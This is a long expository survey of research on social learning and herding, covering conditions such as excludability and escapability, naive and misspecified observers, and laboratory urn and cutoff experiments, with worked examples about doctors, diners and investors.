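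Arieli and Mueller-Frank extended the idea of unbounded signals to this setting in 2021. They require that, for every state, there can be arbitrarily strong signals favoring that state over all the others combined. Agents who see the full history then learn to choose correctly, whatever their preferences. Without this condition, agents do not learn under some preferences. Kartik and colleagues extended the result to other networks, including those where each agent sees only one predecessor.

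The condition is very hard to satisfy. Gaussian signals fail it, and so does any signal for which higher values are always better evidence for higher states. If learning depended on it, agents would rarely learn in models with three or more states.

### Ruling out wrong choices

Kartik and colleagues show that agents with particular preferences can learn from much weaker signals. They call one set of states distinguishable from another if a signal can make an agent almost certain that the state is in the first set and not the second, whatever she believed before, as long as she had not already ruled out the first set. Their condition, excludability, requires that for every pair of choices, the states in which one choice is better are distinguishable from the states in which the other is better, and vice versa.

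Suppose each doctor's loss is the square of the distance between her dose and the right one. A dose of 1 is then better than a dose of 2 if the right dose is 1, and worse if it is 2 or 3. A very low reading is overwhelming evidence that the right dose is 1, and a very high reading is overwhelming evidence that it is 2 or 3. The same holds for the other pairs of doses, so Gaussian signals satisfy excludability here.

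To see why this is enough, suppose the right dose is 2 but everyone is giving 1. Eventually, a doctor gets a reading so high that she is sure 1 is too low. She may give 3, which is also wrong, but she ends the run of 1s. A run of 3s ends when someone gets a very low reading. The social belief can settle only where no signal would change anyone's choice. With excludability, one dose must then be best in every state that is still possible.

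A numerical example from Kartik and colleagues shows how different ruling out a wrong choice can be from finding the right one. The true state is 2, but agents initially think it only 10 per cent likely. With their payoffs, the middle choice can be best only if state 2 is at least 64 per cent likely, and the first agent's signal cannot raise that probability above about 14 per cent. The first agents are therefore certain to choose wrongly. In the simulations, agents switch between the two outer choices until the switching, which is evidence for state 2, eventually leads everyone to settle on the middle choice.

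Agents with Gaussian signals learn whenever the preference between any two choices reverses at most once as the state rises. Many economic models have this property. The result holds in any network with expanding observations, so doctors who see only the previous doctor's dose also learn in probability.

### When the starting belief decides

Excludability fails if one choice is right in both outer states and another is right in the middle one. Chen's December 2026 paper gives an example of this in which learning depends on agents' initial beliefs.

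The example can be described using a disease with three possible causes. The standard drug works against causes 1 and 3, and an alternative works only against cause 2. Each doctor sees which drugs earlier doctors gave, but not the results, and gives the drug more likely to work. A coin toss assigns each doctor one of two tests. One test gives evidence only about cause 1, and its result multiplies the odds of cause 1 against each of the other causes by some number r. A result with r near 0 almost rules out cause 1, and a large r is strong evidence for it. The other test does the same for cause 3.

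The alternative drug is right only if causes 1 and 3 are both absent, and no doctor has both tests. If causes 1 and 3 are each at least as likely as cause 2, a doctor who rules out one of them still has reason to treat the other. Every doctor then gives the standard drug whatever the test result, so a cascade has begun.

Suppose the starting probabilities of the three causes are 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14. Causes 1 and 3 then each have odds of 0.375 against cause 2. If the first doctors all give the standard drug, both odds rise to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.92, and so on towards 1, so the three causes become almost equally likely. Doctors keep using their tests but become less and less likely to give the alternative, as in a limit cascade.

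From this start, the social belief in cause 2 can settle only at 1/3 or at 1, and its average must equal its starting value of 8/14, so it settles at 1/3 in 9/14 of cases. In those cases everyone gives the standard drug, which is wrong a third of the time. The doctors therefore end up with the wrong drug in 3/14 of all cases, or about 21 per cent.

Now change the starting probabilities slightly, to 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14. The table shows what happens if every doctor gives the standard drug.

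| Doctors so far | Odds of cause 1 against cause 2 | Odds of cause 3 against cause 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.72 |

After two doctors, cause 1 is more likely than cause 2. A doctor with the test for cause 3 then gives the standard drug whatever the result, because cause 1 is likely enough on its own to justify it. Only a doctor who has almost ruled out cause 1 would give the alternative, and her result does not help distinguish cause 2 from cause 3. So when the next doctor gives the standard drug, observers become more confident of cause 1 but learn nothing about how likely cause 3 is relative to cause 2.

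The odds of cause 3 stay at 0.72, so they never reach 1, where a cascade would start. The odds of cause 1 rise by about 0.14 with each doctor. If the true cause is 2, a doctor eventually sees a test result that almost rules out cause 1, and so gives the alternative. The chance that the next thousand doctors would all give the standard drug is less than 1 per cent.

Chen proves that the doctors learn from almost every starting belief outside the cascade region. The exceptions cover no area on a map of possible beliefs, and they include every belief in which causes 1 and 3 are equally likely and cause 2 is more likely than either. Inside the cascade region, nobody learns. The same signals and preferences can therefore lead to learning from some starting beliefs and to wrong herds from others. This cannot happen with two states and a finite number of choices.

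Chen's example refutes a conjecture from a working-paper version of Kartik and colleagues' article. They conjectured that if agents with two choices learn, some endless sequence of choices has a positive probability in every state where the same choice is right. This would have implied that when excludability fails, wrong herds occur from every starting belief that leaves all states possible. In Chen's example, excludability fails, but the doctors still learn from most starting beliefs outside the cascade region. When they learn, observers can eventually tell cause 1 from cause 3, although the same drug treats both, so no endless sequence of choices has a positive probability under both causes.

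Small changes in the signals can change whether the doctors learn the truth. If a signal that almost rules out cause 1 also slightly favours cause 3 over cause 2, the doctors still learn from almost every starting belief outside the cascade region. If it slightly favours cause 2 over cause 3 instead, wrong herds occur from every starting belief that leaves all causes possible.

### Escapability, and a choice that restores learning

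Chen's general condition, escapability, requires that for every choice, a signal can be arbitrarily strong evidence that the choice is not the best one. Signals must be able to distinguish the states in which something else is better, as a group, from the states in which that choice is best. If escapability fails, wrong herds occur from at least some starting beliefs.

A weaker condition, pairwise escapability, requires only that each state in which a choice is wrong be distinguishable from each state in which it is best, taken one pair at a time. If this fails, wrong herds occur from every starting belief that leaves all states possible. In the disease example, a test can be overwhelming evidence for cause 2 against cause 1, or against cause 3, but not against both. Pairwise escapability therefore holds but escapability fails, so whether wrong herds occur may depend on the starting belief.

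Escapability is easier to satisfy than excludability because the evidence only has to show that a choice is wrong, not that any particular alternative is better. For the same reason, it does not guarantee learning in general.

Another of Chen's examples shows how the available choices matter. A share is undervalued, fairly priced or overvalued, and investors get Gaussian readings centred on 1, 2 or 3 respectively. Their payoffs are:

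| | Undervalued | Fairly priced | Overvalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a large amount | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Do not trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell a small amount | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Buying pays when the share is overvalued because investors hope to ride the bubble. Suppose first that they can only buy or not trade, and that the three states are equally likely. Not trading is better only if a fair price is more than 50 per cent likely, but a single reading can make it at most 45 per cent likely. So everyone buys, and they are wrong a third of the time, when the price is fair. Chen proves that with these two choices, wrong herds occur from every starting belief that leaves all three states possible.

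If investors can also sell, they learn whatever their starting beliefs. If the first investor initially thinks the three possibilities equally likely, she sells when her reading is above about 3. The probability of such a reading is about 2 per cent if the share is undervalued, 16 per cent if it is fairly priced and 50 per cent if it is overvalued, so her choice is now informative. Buying is now the best choice only when the share is undervalued, and a high enough reading can be overwhelming evidence that it is not.

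Although selling is the wrong choice when the price is fair, the option to sell helps investors discover that the price is fair, because someone with a high reading can sell and break a run of buying. Excludability still fails because it compares choices two at a time, and the option to sell doesn't change the comparison between buying and not trading. So with more than two choices, excludability is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

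The type of signal still matters. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right than on the left, a high reading is never more than about 2.7 times as likely for a fairly priced share as for an undervalued one. Pairwise escapability then fails, and investors may wrongly herd on buying from any starting belief that rules out no state, even when they can sell.

Chen also identifies a class of problems in which the starting belief does not affect whether agents learn the truth. In these problems, states and signals are ordered from low to high, and higher signals favour higher states. There are finitely many choices, each state has a single best choice, and each choice is best over an unbroken range of states. If escapability holds, agents learn whatever their starting belief. If it fails, wrong herds occur for every starting belief that leaves all states possible.

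### Shared signals and visible outcomes

*Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) studies agents whose signals are correlated, as when investors read newsletters with the same sources. Each agent's signal is a copy of the previous agent's with some probability and a fresh draw otherwise. There are two states, and a herd always forms. In the paper's example, one state has a starting probability of 60 per cent and signals are right 70 per cent of the time. A wrong herd forms 22 per cent of the time if signals are independent and 30 per cent if everyone gets the same signal. As the chance of copying increases between these extremes, the risk repeatedly rises and then suddenly drops. For example, it falls from 25.5 to 24.7 per cent when the chance of copying passes about 30 per cent. The drops occur because copying makes a run of identical choices weaker evidence.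 At certain levels of copying, agents start to need one more matching choice before they ignore their own signals, and that extra choice reveals another signal. If signals are only slightly more accurate than the starting belief, some copying can make wrong herds less likely than they are with independent signals.

Sometimes agents see how others fared but not what they chose. A doctor may hear that a patient recovered without knowing which drug the patient took. Wolitzky (2018), in *Learning from Others' Outcomes*, studied this problem for people choosing between a safe action with a known success rate and a risky one whose success rate depends on the state. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, studied it in the sequential model and found that agents learn the truth if their own signals are poor enough, but not if they are highly accurate. If doctors'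 private evidence is weak, others can predict what they prescribe and so can tell which drug an outcome reflects. Accurate private evidence makes prescriptions harder to predict, so the outcomes are harder to interpret. Chen notes that in this model the starting belief can matter even with two states.

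## What happens when agents misread what others' choices mean?

Nearly all the results so far assume that agents know how the people before them reasoned. Under this assumption, a diner who sees a hundred visits to restaurant A knows that most of those visitors were following one another. A diner who overlooks this takes the crowd as much stronger evidence than it is. Economists call such agents misspecified because they apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to a wrong model of other people.

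### Taking every choice at face value

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies naive agents, who treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's own signal. They make this mistake because they overlook that others were learning too, not because they think others are foolish.

In the binary model with the own-tip rule, naive diners make the same choices as rational ones but hold different beliefs. After ten visits to A, a rational diner counts two tips for A and a naive diner counts ten. A single newspaper review against A, as reliable as a tip, can end a rational cascade of any length, but ending a naive cascade of ten visits would take nine such reviews.

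Naive diners also choose differently from rational ones when choices carry more information. Suppose each diner marks the exact probability she gives to A, as on the scale in the previous section, and signals are unbounded. Rational diners learn the truth, and each needs to see only the last mark. Naive diners who see all the marks add the log-odds implied by every mark to those from their own signal. Let s₁ be the log-odds from the first diner's signal, s₂ those from the second's, and so on. The second diner correctly marks s₁ + s₂. The third adds s₁, s₁ + s₂ and her own s₃, so she counts the first signal twice, and the fourth counts it four times.

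| Diner | Weight on s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | | | | |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | | | |
| 3rd | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 4th | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 5th | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Far down the line, the first signal has half the total weight, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. With the Gaussian signals from the first section, an endless line of naive diners is therefore exactly as accurate as one person with three signals. The diners end up certain of the wrong restaurant about 19 per cent of the time. Eyster and Rabin simulated the case in which all private beliefs are equally common and found that about 11 per cent of lines end this way.

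When naive diners settle on the wrong restaurant, a strong private signal rarely corrects the mistake. The social log-odds roughly double with each diner, so the signal needed to reverse them doubles too. Signals that strong become rare so quickly that, with positive probability, none ever arrives in time. Rational observers are rarely so confident in the wrong choice because their social belief is a martingale, whereas naive beliefs that favour A tend to rise further as later diners count the same evidence again.

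Eyster and Rabin conclude that if naive diners' marks stay between 90 and 99 per cent for a very long time, A is probably the worse restaurant. Each diner thinks she has seen so much evidence for A that only a strong signal for B could keep her mark below 99 per cent.

Watching others can make naive diners worse off, which never happens to rational ones. Suppose a diner's loss is the fourth power of the distance between her mark and the truth, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A diner who ignored all evidence and marked one half would lose 1/16, or about 0.06, while naive diners far down the line lose about 0.11 on average. With the ordinary squared loss, naive diners still gain from watching.

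More private evidence does not necessarily help. In Eyster and Rabin's model, three naive people take turns forever, each getting a new signal every turn. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two. But because they watch one another, the weight they give old signals grows by a factor of about 1.6 per turn, and all three may become certain of the wrong answer.

Overcounting does not always prevent learning. Bohren cites work by Guarino and Jehiel in which the extra weight on early signals grows only in proportion to the number of agents in line. Later signals can then outweigh early ones, and agents learn the truth.

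### Naive agents do better when they see less

A naive diner who sees only the last mark reaches the same belief as a rational diner would. She is wrong about where her predecessor's belief came from, but that belief is correct, and when she adds her own signal to it, every signal counts once. If she sees two marks, she again counts some signals more than once.

The table uses Gaussian signals. The second column gives the number of independent signals that would make one person as accurate as naive diners far down the line.

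| What each naive diner sees | Equivalent number of signals | Long-run chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier marks | 3 | 19% |
| The last two marks | 4.2 | 15% |
| All earlier marks, each counted at half strength | 5 | 13% |
| All earlier marks, each counted at one-tenth strength | 21 | 1% |
| The last mark only | no limit | 0% |

The rows with reduced strength represent weaker ties between people. In separate work on naive agents in networks, Dasaratha and He likewise found that denser links make a wrong outcome more likely. One would expect the opposite with rational agents in a line, who can only benefit from seeing more of their predecessors' choices.

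When diners can only choose between two restaurants, seeing only one earlier choice no longer fully protects naive diners from mistakes. Suppose all private beliefs are equally common. A naive diner thinks her predecessor is right 75 per cent of the time, however late in the line he is, so she copies him only if her own private belief is between 25 and 75 per cent. The chance of a mistake falls from 25 per cent for the first diner to 18.75 per cent for the second and 15.6 per cent for the third, and eventually levels off at 12.5 per cent. Rational diners would trust their predecessors more the later they were in the line, and the chance of a mistake would fall towards 0.

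Naive diners do slightly worse when they see the full history than when they see only the last choice. With the full history, they treat each visit as multiplying the odds by 3, and they herd on the wrong restaurant about 15 per cent of the time.

### What careful agents would do instead

Rational agents avoid double counting by giving some earlier choices no weight or even negative weight. Eyster and Rabin (2012), in *The Limits to Imitation in Rational Observational Learning*, call negative weighting anti-imitation. In their main example, three people report their beliefs at the same time in each round, after seeing all earlier rounds.

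Suppose that all three people in the first round mark 0.9 for A, and so do all three in the second round. All six think A is probably better, but someone who sees their marks should conclude that B is better, with odds of 729 to 1. Each first-round mark reveals a signal worth 9 to 1 for A, so the three together give odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, for A. A second-round person who saw those marks and still marked only 0.9 must have had a signal worth 81 to 1 for B. Three such signals outweigh the first three by 729 to 1.

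If the first three had been more confident and the second three had marked the same as before, the case for B would be even stronger. When marks reveal beliefs, anti-imitation arises roughly when an agent sees three people, two of whom saw the third but not each other. She then has to subtract the third person's mark once, like the fourth diner in the earlier shared-source example.

This can also happen with ordinary choices. Suppose each diner gets a tip for A, a tip for B or no tip, and may eat at home if not confident enough about either restaurant. In the first round, one person goes to A and two stay at home. In the second round, all three stay at home. Anyone in the second round with no tip, or with a tip for A, would have followed the first visitor to A, so all three must have had tips for B. There are now three known tips for B and one for A, so everyone in the third round goes to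 B, although nobody has been seen there yet.

Even when people choose one at a time and see every earlier choice, a rational agent gives most weight to the latest one. In *Rational Observational Learning*, Eyster and Rabin (2011) point out that the choices A, A, B can be better evidence for B than B, B, B. For example, suppose that diners are choosing between restaurants A and B, and that one in ten has a tip, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and follows it. A first diner without a tip picks at random, and later diners without tips copy the one before them. After B, B, B, the probability that B is better is 58 per cent, because the second and third diners were probably just copying. After A, A, B, it is 88 per cent, because only a diner with a tip for B would have switched from A.

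Eyster and Rabin doubt that people often go against the beliefs of everyone they observe. Their doubt makes rational learning hard to defend as a description of behaviour, because in settings other than the simplest line it requires people to do this at least occasionally.

### Misjudging how many people think for themselves

Fully naive agents assume that nobody learns from anyone else. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, considers a wider range of errors. In her model, some agents see the full history, and the rest see nothing and follow their own signals. Those who see the history know that both kinds exist, but may overestimate or underestimate how common each is by any amount.

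Suppose 10 per cent of diners follow only their own tips, and tips are right 70 per cent of the time. Once a crowd has formed, only these lone diners leave it, like the revealers in the agreed rules. Those who leave make up 3 per cent of all diners if the crowd is right and 7 per cent if it is wrong.

If later diners think that 20 per cent of diners decide alone, when only 10 per cent do, they expect 6 per cent to go against the crowd when it is right and 14 per cent when it is wrong. When the crowd is wrong, they see 7 per cent go against it. This is much closer to 6 than to 14, so they become ever more certain of the wrong restaurant. If they think that only 5 per cent decide alone, they expect 1.5 per cent to go against the crowd when it is right and 3.5 per cent when it is wrong. When the crowd is right, they see 3 per cent go against it, which is closer to 3.5. They start to doubt a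 correct belief, and their beliefs never settle.

The table gives the boundaries for 70 per cent tips.

| True share who decide alone | Beliefs never settle if others think the share is below | Wrong herds are possible if others think the share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 31.4% | 71.8% |
| 80% | 49.9% | no such limit |

Between the two boundaries, those who see the history learn the truth with probability 1. Bohren proves that such a range always exists and includes the true share. When more than about 71 per cent of diners decide alone, even fully naive diners learn the truth, because the choices contain enough new information to outweigh any double counting.

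The two kinds of error call for different public information campaigns. When agents overestimate how much new information others' choices reveal, a campaign should come early, because beliefs become harder to change as the herd grows. Bohren's example is parents who treat other parents' refusals to vaccinate as independent evidence. When agents underestimate it, the campaign's timing matters little, but it has to continue, because even a correct herd breaks up without it.

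### Groups whose members make different errors

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, extend this approach to many kinds of error and to groups whose members make different errors. They find that agents whose models are close enough to correct still learn the truth. The result requires that, whatever people believe, one choice is more common when A is better and another is more common when B is better. The lone diners in Bohren's model guarantee this.

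Naive agents can learn better when their errors differ. Suppose that 30 per cent of diners decide alone and that all private beliefs are equally common. If the other diners all think this share is 60 per cent, they may herd on the wrong restaurant, which can happen when their estimate is above 48 per cent. If their estimates average 60 per cent but differ enough, they always learn the truth. The less naive diners recognise the better restaurant, and the more naive ones reach the right answer by reading too much into those diners' choices. A government that knew only the average error would therefore sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

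The effect is worse when agents reason to different depths. Suppose one group follows its own signals, a second naively thinks everyone belongs to the first, and a third thinks nearly everyone belongs to the second and tries to correct for the second group's herding. Bohren and Hauser show that the second and third groups then never agree in the long run. Either they become certain of opposite answers or their beliefs never settle.

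Suppose the second group has become certain of A. Members of the third group know this, so they learn almost nothing from another visit to A. But they think each visit to B comes from one of the rare people who follow their own signals, so they count it as evidence for B and become increasingly certain of B. If most people are in the first group, the naive second group is right and the more sophisticated third group is wrong. Reasoning one step further therefore helps people only if their beliefs about others are accurate.

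People who read their own signals correctly can also go wrong because they don't notice other people's biases. Bohren and Hauser consider partisans, who interpret their signals with a slant towards one state, alongside unbiased people who assume that everyone is unbiased. Both groups have the same long-run outcome. In one of their examples, 10 per cent of people follow only their own signals. If 80 per cent are unbiased, everyone who watches others learns the truth however strong the partisans' bias is, but if only half are unbiased, they learn it only when the bias is mild enough.

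### When a tiny error about tastes is enough

*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows that even a tiny error about how tastes are distributed can destroy learning. The agents are a very large population rather than a line, and they decide repeatedly whether to buy a product whose quality can take any value in some range. Each person gets one private signal at the start, then sees one randomly chosen person's decision in each period, and never observes the product's quality directly. Tastes differ, and if everyone knows how they are distributed, everyone eventually learns the quality.

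A simple example shows how learning can fail. Suppose quality lies between −1 and 1, and a person buys if her estimate of quality plus her taste is above 0. Tastes follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but everyone thinks the standard deviation is 0.95. The product's quality is 0.8, and everyone already believes this. They expect 80.0 per cent of people to buy, but only 78.8 per cent do, so they lower their estimate to 0.76, the quality that best explains this share. Fewer people then buy, and everyone lowers the estimate again, by 5 per cent each time.

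The estimate ends up at 0, whatever the true quality. Nobody ever discovers the error, because at an estimate of 0 people expect half the population to buy, and half do. (In this version, everyone sees the whole population's purchases in each period. If each person sees one purchase per period, beliefs move more slowly but end in the same place.)

Other small errors have different effects. If people think tastes vary 5 per cent more than they do, the estimate moves away from 0 by 5 per cent each time, until it reaches 1 for good products and −1 for bad ones. If people think that everyone likes the product 0.05 more than they really do, the estimate falls until it reaches −1, even for the best product. Overestimating the number of fake recommendations has a similar effect.

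These failures depend on the private signals stopping after the first period. From then on, the quality affects purchases only through what people already believe, so no new evidence corrects a mistaken belief. Frick and colleagues call this decoupling. In Bohren's model, by contrast, some agents always act on new signals. If everyone in the random-matching model kept receiving private signals, a tiny error would have only a tiny effect, though a small error could still lead people far from the truth if those signals were very weak.

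The same 5 per cent error would do no harm if quality could only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At an estimate of 0.5, people would expect 70.1 per cent to buy and see 69.1 per cent, and 0.5 would still be by far the best explanation for what they saw. With any finite number of possible states, small enough errors are harmless, but the more states there are, the smaller the errors have to be. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank or a consumer agency might therefore do better to release only vague information, because people make fewer mistakes when they have fewer possibilities to tell apart.

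### Errors that help

Some errors make choices more informative. An overconfident diner, like one of Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs, follows her own tip when she would do better to follow the crowd, so later diners can infer her tip from her choice.

Suppose every diner counts her own tip as two tips and other people's as one, and everyone knows this. If tips are right 70 per cent of the time, a cascade now needs a lead of three visits, as in the planner's solution described earlier, so it is wrong only 7.3 per cent of the time. But a diner who follows her own tip against a lead of two is right only 30 per cent of the time, whereas she would be right 70 per cent of the time if she followed the lead.

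As overconfidence grows, the final herd is more likely to be right but takes longer to form. If each diner counts her own tip as ten tips, a cascade is almost never wrong, but on average about 27 diners choose before one starts, and nearly a third of those diners choose wrongly. If nobody ever follows the crowd, diners are wrong 30 per cent of the time, however long the line gets. If only a fixed share of diners never follow the crowd, and the others know that share, the others learn the truth while the overconfident diners are still wrong 30 per cent of the time. In the long run, diners make fewer mistakes on average with this mix than with no overconfident diners, as long as the overconfident make up less than about 52 per cent of the line.

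Agents can also help one another learn by underrating other people's information, which Arieli and colleagues call condescension. They found that mild condescension improves learning, but too much makes it worse, as does overrating that information.

The reason is clearest when all private beliefs are equally common, so that F(q) behaves like q^α near 0 with α = 1. Suppose diners see the full history but think that other diners' signals have a value of α other than 1. If they think α is higher, they think strong signals are rarer than they are. The table shows how fast the chance that a diner leaves a crowd of n falls as n grows.

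| Value of α that diners assume | Chance of leaving a wrong crowd falls like | Chance of leaving a right crowd falls like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (overrate others) | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | Some wrong herds last for ever |
| 1 (correct) | 1/n | 1/n² | Diners learn the truth, but not efficiently |
| 1.5 (mild condescension) | 1/n^(2/3) | 1/n^(4/3) | Diners learn efficiently |
| 3 (strong condescension) | 1/n^(1/3) | 1/n^(2/3) | Diners keep leaving right crowds |

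Diners who underrate one another give less weight to a long run of visits to A, so they go elsewhere on weaker evidence, much as a planner could instruct them to do. After a thousand visits to A, a mildly condescending diner has about a one in 125 chance of going elsewhere if the crowd is wrong, but only about one in 70,000 if it is right.

The benefit ends when the assumed α reaches 2. The chances of leaving a right crowd then add up to infinity, so diners never settle on the better restaurant. Above 2, right crowds break up so often that the chance of a mistake no longer tends to 0. In this example, if the assumed α is even slightly below 1, the chances of leaving a wrong crowd have a finite sum, so a wrong herd can last for ever. If the assumed α is ½ and B is better, there is about an 8 per cent chance that every diner goes to A.

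## What do people do in experiments?

Economists have tested parts of this theory in laboratories, where the experimenter knows the state and every private signal. The experimenter can therefore check whether subjects copied others against their own evidence, which is rarely possible with field data.

### The urn experiment

The standard design comes from *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997). The experimenter picks one of two urns at random without revealing which. Six subjects then take turns guessing the urn. Before guessing, each subject privately sees one ball drawn from it, which indicates the correct urn two times in three. She also knows all earlier guesses, and she earns money if she is right.

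Anderson and Holt's experiment follows the binary model. Each subject's ball indicates the right urn 67 per cent of the time, so a cascade should begin once one urn leads by two guesses. If subjects who are indifferent between the urns guess the one their own ball indicates, one cascade in five should be on the wrong urn. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made them possible.

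Cascades broke more easily than in the model. Of the 45 such rounds that Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues counted in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, 64 per cent had a cascade that lasted to the sixth guess and 27 per cent had one that broke. Subjects whose ball contradicted a cascade guessed against it more than a quarter of the time. Nearly 5 per cent of subjects whose ball agreed with the cascade also guessed against it, though they had no evidence for doing so.

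### Cascades that break and re-form

A line of six is too short to show whether cascades last. In 2002 and 2003 Goeree and colleagues ran lines of 20 and 40 subjects at Caltech and UCLA. Each subject's ball matched the urn with probability either 5/9 or 6/9. The researchers counted a cascade whenever one urn led by two guesses, whether or not subjects were ignoring their balls. A guess against the cascade broke it and cut the lead to one, so a new cascade could start with the next guess.

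| Balls right | Subjects in line | Lines | Lines with one unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Average length, in guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 in 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 in 9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 in 9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

In the binary model, every line would have a single cascade that lasted to the end, but 92 per cent of the lines in the laboratory had at least one cascade that broke.

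Of the subjects who broke a cascade, 84 per cent had a ball that contradicted it, so most breaks carried information. The lines therefore tended to correct themselves. A broken cascade usually re-formed on the same urn, but wrong cascades changed to right ones more than 21 per cent of the time, while right ones changed to wrong ones less than 6 per cent of the time.

The strength of the signals mattered far more than the binary model implies. When a subject with a contrary ball faces a lead of two, breaking the cascade lowers her chance of being right only from 56 to 44 per cent if balls are right five times in nine, but from 75 to 25 per cent if they are right 75 per cent of the time. Goeree and colleagues ran one extra session with the more accurate balls, and 28 of its 30 lines of 20 subjects had a single unbroken cascade.

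### How noisy choices change the theory

Subjects thus seem to make mistakes more often when mistakes are cheap. Goeree and colleagues build this into a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone sometimes makes the worse choice and everyone allows for this when interpreting others. A subject who gives urn A the probability π guesses A with probability

1 / [1 + e^(−λ(2π − 1))].

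If λ is 0, a participant guesses at random, and if λ is very large, she almost always makes the better choice. The estimate of λ from all four treatments together is about 6.1.

Suppose each ball indicates the correct urn two times in three and the social odds for A are 4 to 1. In the binary model, everyone guesses A and the odds stay at 4 to 1 forever. In the noisy model, a subject whose ball favours B guesses B 11.5 per cent of the time, and a subject whose ball favours A guesses B 0.9 per cent of the time. A guess of B is therefore more likely if the urn is B (8.0 per cent) than if it is A (4.4 per cent). Seeing a guess of B lowers the odds to about 2.2, while seeing another guess of A raises them slightly, to about 4.15.

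Every guess carries some information, so the social belief cannot settle at any point short of certainty. Goeree and colleagues prove that it converges to the truth with probability 1, even though the signals are bounded. In their model, mistakes depend on the evidence, so later subjects can learn from them. The noisy agents that Smith and Sørensen studied do not have this effect, because they choose without regard to the evidence.

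Observers learn the truth, but the chance of a mistaken guess doesn't tend to 0, because even a subject who was certain of A would guess B about 0.2 per cent of the time.

The basic model implies that indifferent subjects toss a coin, but 85 per cent of them followed their own ball. The model fits much better if it assumes that subjects overweight their own ball, which they count as about two and a half balls on the best estimate. A contrary ball then outweighs a lead of two, so cascades start later, as they do among the overconfident diners in the previous section.

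Goeree and colleagues calculated subjects' beliefs from their guesses with the fitted model rather than asking for them, so the rise in those beliefs partly reflects the model's assumptions. But accuracy, which they observed directly, also rose along the line among subjects who drew misleading balls.

### Telling a herd from a cascade

In an urn experiment, when a subject's ball supports the choice most people before her made, her decision doesn't show what she would have done if the ball had pointed the other way. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, avoided this problem by asking subjects to decide how they would respond to their signals before seeing them.

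Eight subjects play the game from Çelen and Kariv's theoretical model, in which signals are numbers between −10 and 10 and A is correct if their sum is positive. After seeing all the earlier choices, each subject states a cutoff. She then learns her number, and the computer chooses A for her if the number is above the cutoff and B if it is below.

A subject who states a cutoff of −10 will choose A whatever her number, so she is in a cascade. A subject who states −8 will probably choose A too, but she would choose differently if her number were below −8. If all eight subjects choose A with cutoffs like −8, they form a herd but are not in a cascade.

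Rational subjects who see a growing run of As would state cutoffs of −5, −7.5, −8.75 and so on, halving the distance to −10 each time. Because the cutoff never reaches −10, they would never enter a cascade, yet all eight would choose alike in about 58 per cent of rounds. Çelen and Kariv report that a generalized form of Bayesian reasoning, which allows for limits on other people's rationality, adequately explains their subjects' behaviour when they see the full history.

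### Seeing only the previous choice

The same reasoning did not explain behaviour when subjects saw only the choice just before theirs. Çelen and Kariv (2005) repeated the experiment with this restriction in *An experimental test of observational learning under imperfect information*. Imitation was much rarer than with the full history, as expected, but also rarer than the theory predicts.

Forty subjects, in groups of eight, played 15 rounds. A rational subject always sets her cutoff so that she is more likely to make the same choice as her predecessor. According to Çelen and colleagues, the subjects did so in only 44.2 per cent of decisions. In 39.2 per cent they made the opposite choice more likely, and in 16.6 per cent they ignored the predecessor by setting a cutoff of 0.

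Many subjects leaned against their predecessor, and 40 per cent did so in six to eight of their 15 rounds. In theory, the cutoff, measured in the direction of the predecessor's choice, should rise from 5 for the second subject to 8.2 for the eighth. The estimated average cutoffs ranged from −0.4 to 2.1, and the overall average was about 1.2.

Doubts about whether predecessors reasoned well can hardly explain such a low average. Suppose a subject thinks the person before her looked only at his own number. If he chose A, his number was 5 on average, so she should still set a cutoff of 5 in his direction. A cutoff of 1.2 would be right only if about three quarters of predecessors chose at random.

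The average also combines two different patterns. When subjects leaned towards their predecessor, their cutoffs were close to the theoretical ones, but when they leaned against him, they often did so strongly. Çelen and colleagues report that a rule of following one's own signal predicts these choices better than Bayes' rule does.

This weakens one practical lesson of the theory, that rational agents who see one earlier choice can eventually do about as well as agents who see them all. They can do so only because they copy whenever copying is the better bet, which these subjects did not always do.

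### Words and actions

Çelen and colleagues then let subjects advise the next person. In one version, each subject saw only her predecessor's advice to choose A or B, and in another she also saw his choice. Subjects earned $2 for a correct choice and another $1 if the next person chose correctly, so they had an incentive to give honest advice.

In theory, a subject's advice should carry the same information as her choice, because once she has seen her number she can do no better than recommend what she chose. But subjects trusted advice far more than choices.

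| What the subject saw | Leaned towards it | Cutoff of 0 | Leaned against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's choice | 44.2% | 16.6% | 39.2% |
| Predecessor's advice | 74.1% | 9.1% | 16.8% |
| Both, in agreement | 84.2% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Both, in conflict (measured against the advice) | 60.2% | 15.7% | 24.1% |

Subjects chose correctly, given the information available, 62.5 per cent of the time when they saw only a predecessor's choice, 72.0 per cent when they received only advice and 76.8 per cent when they had both.

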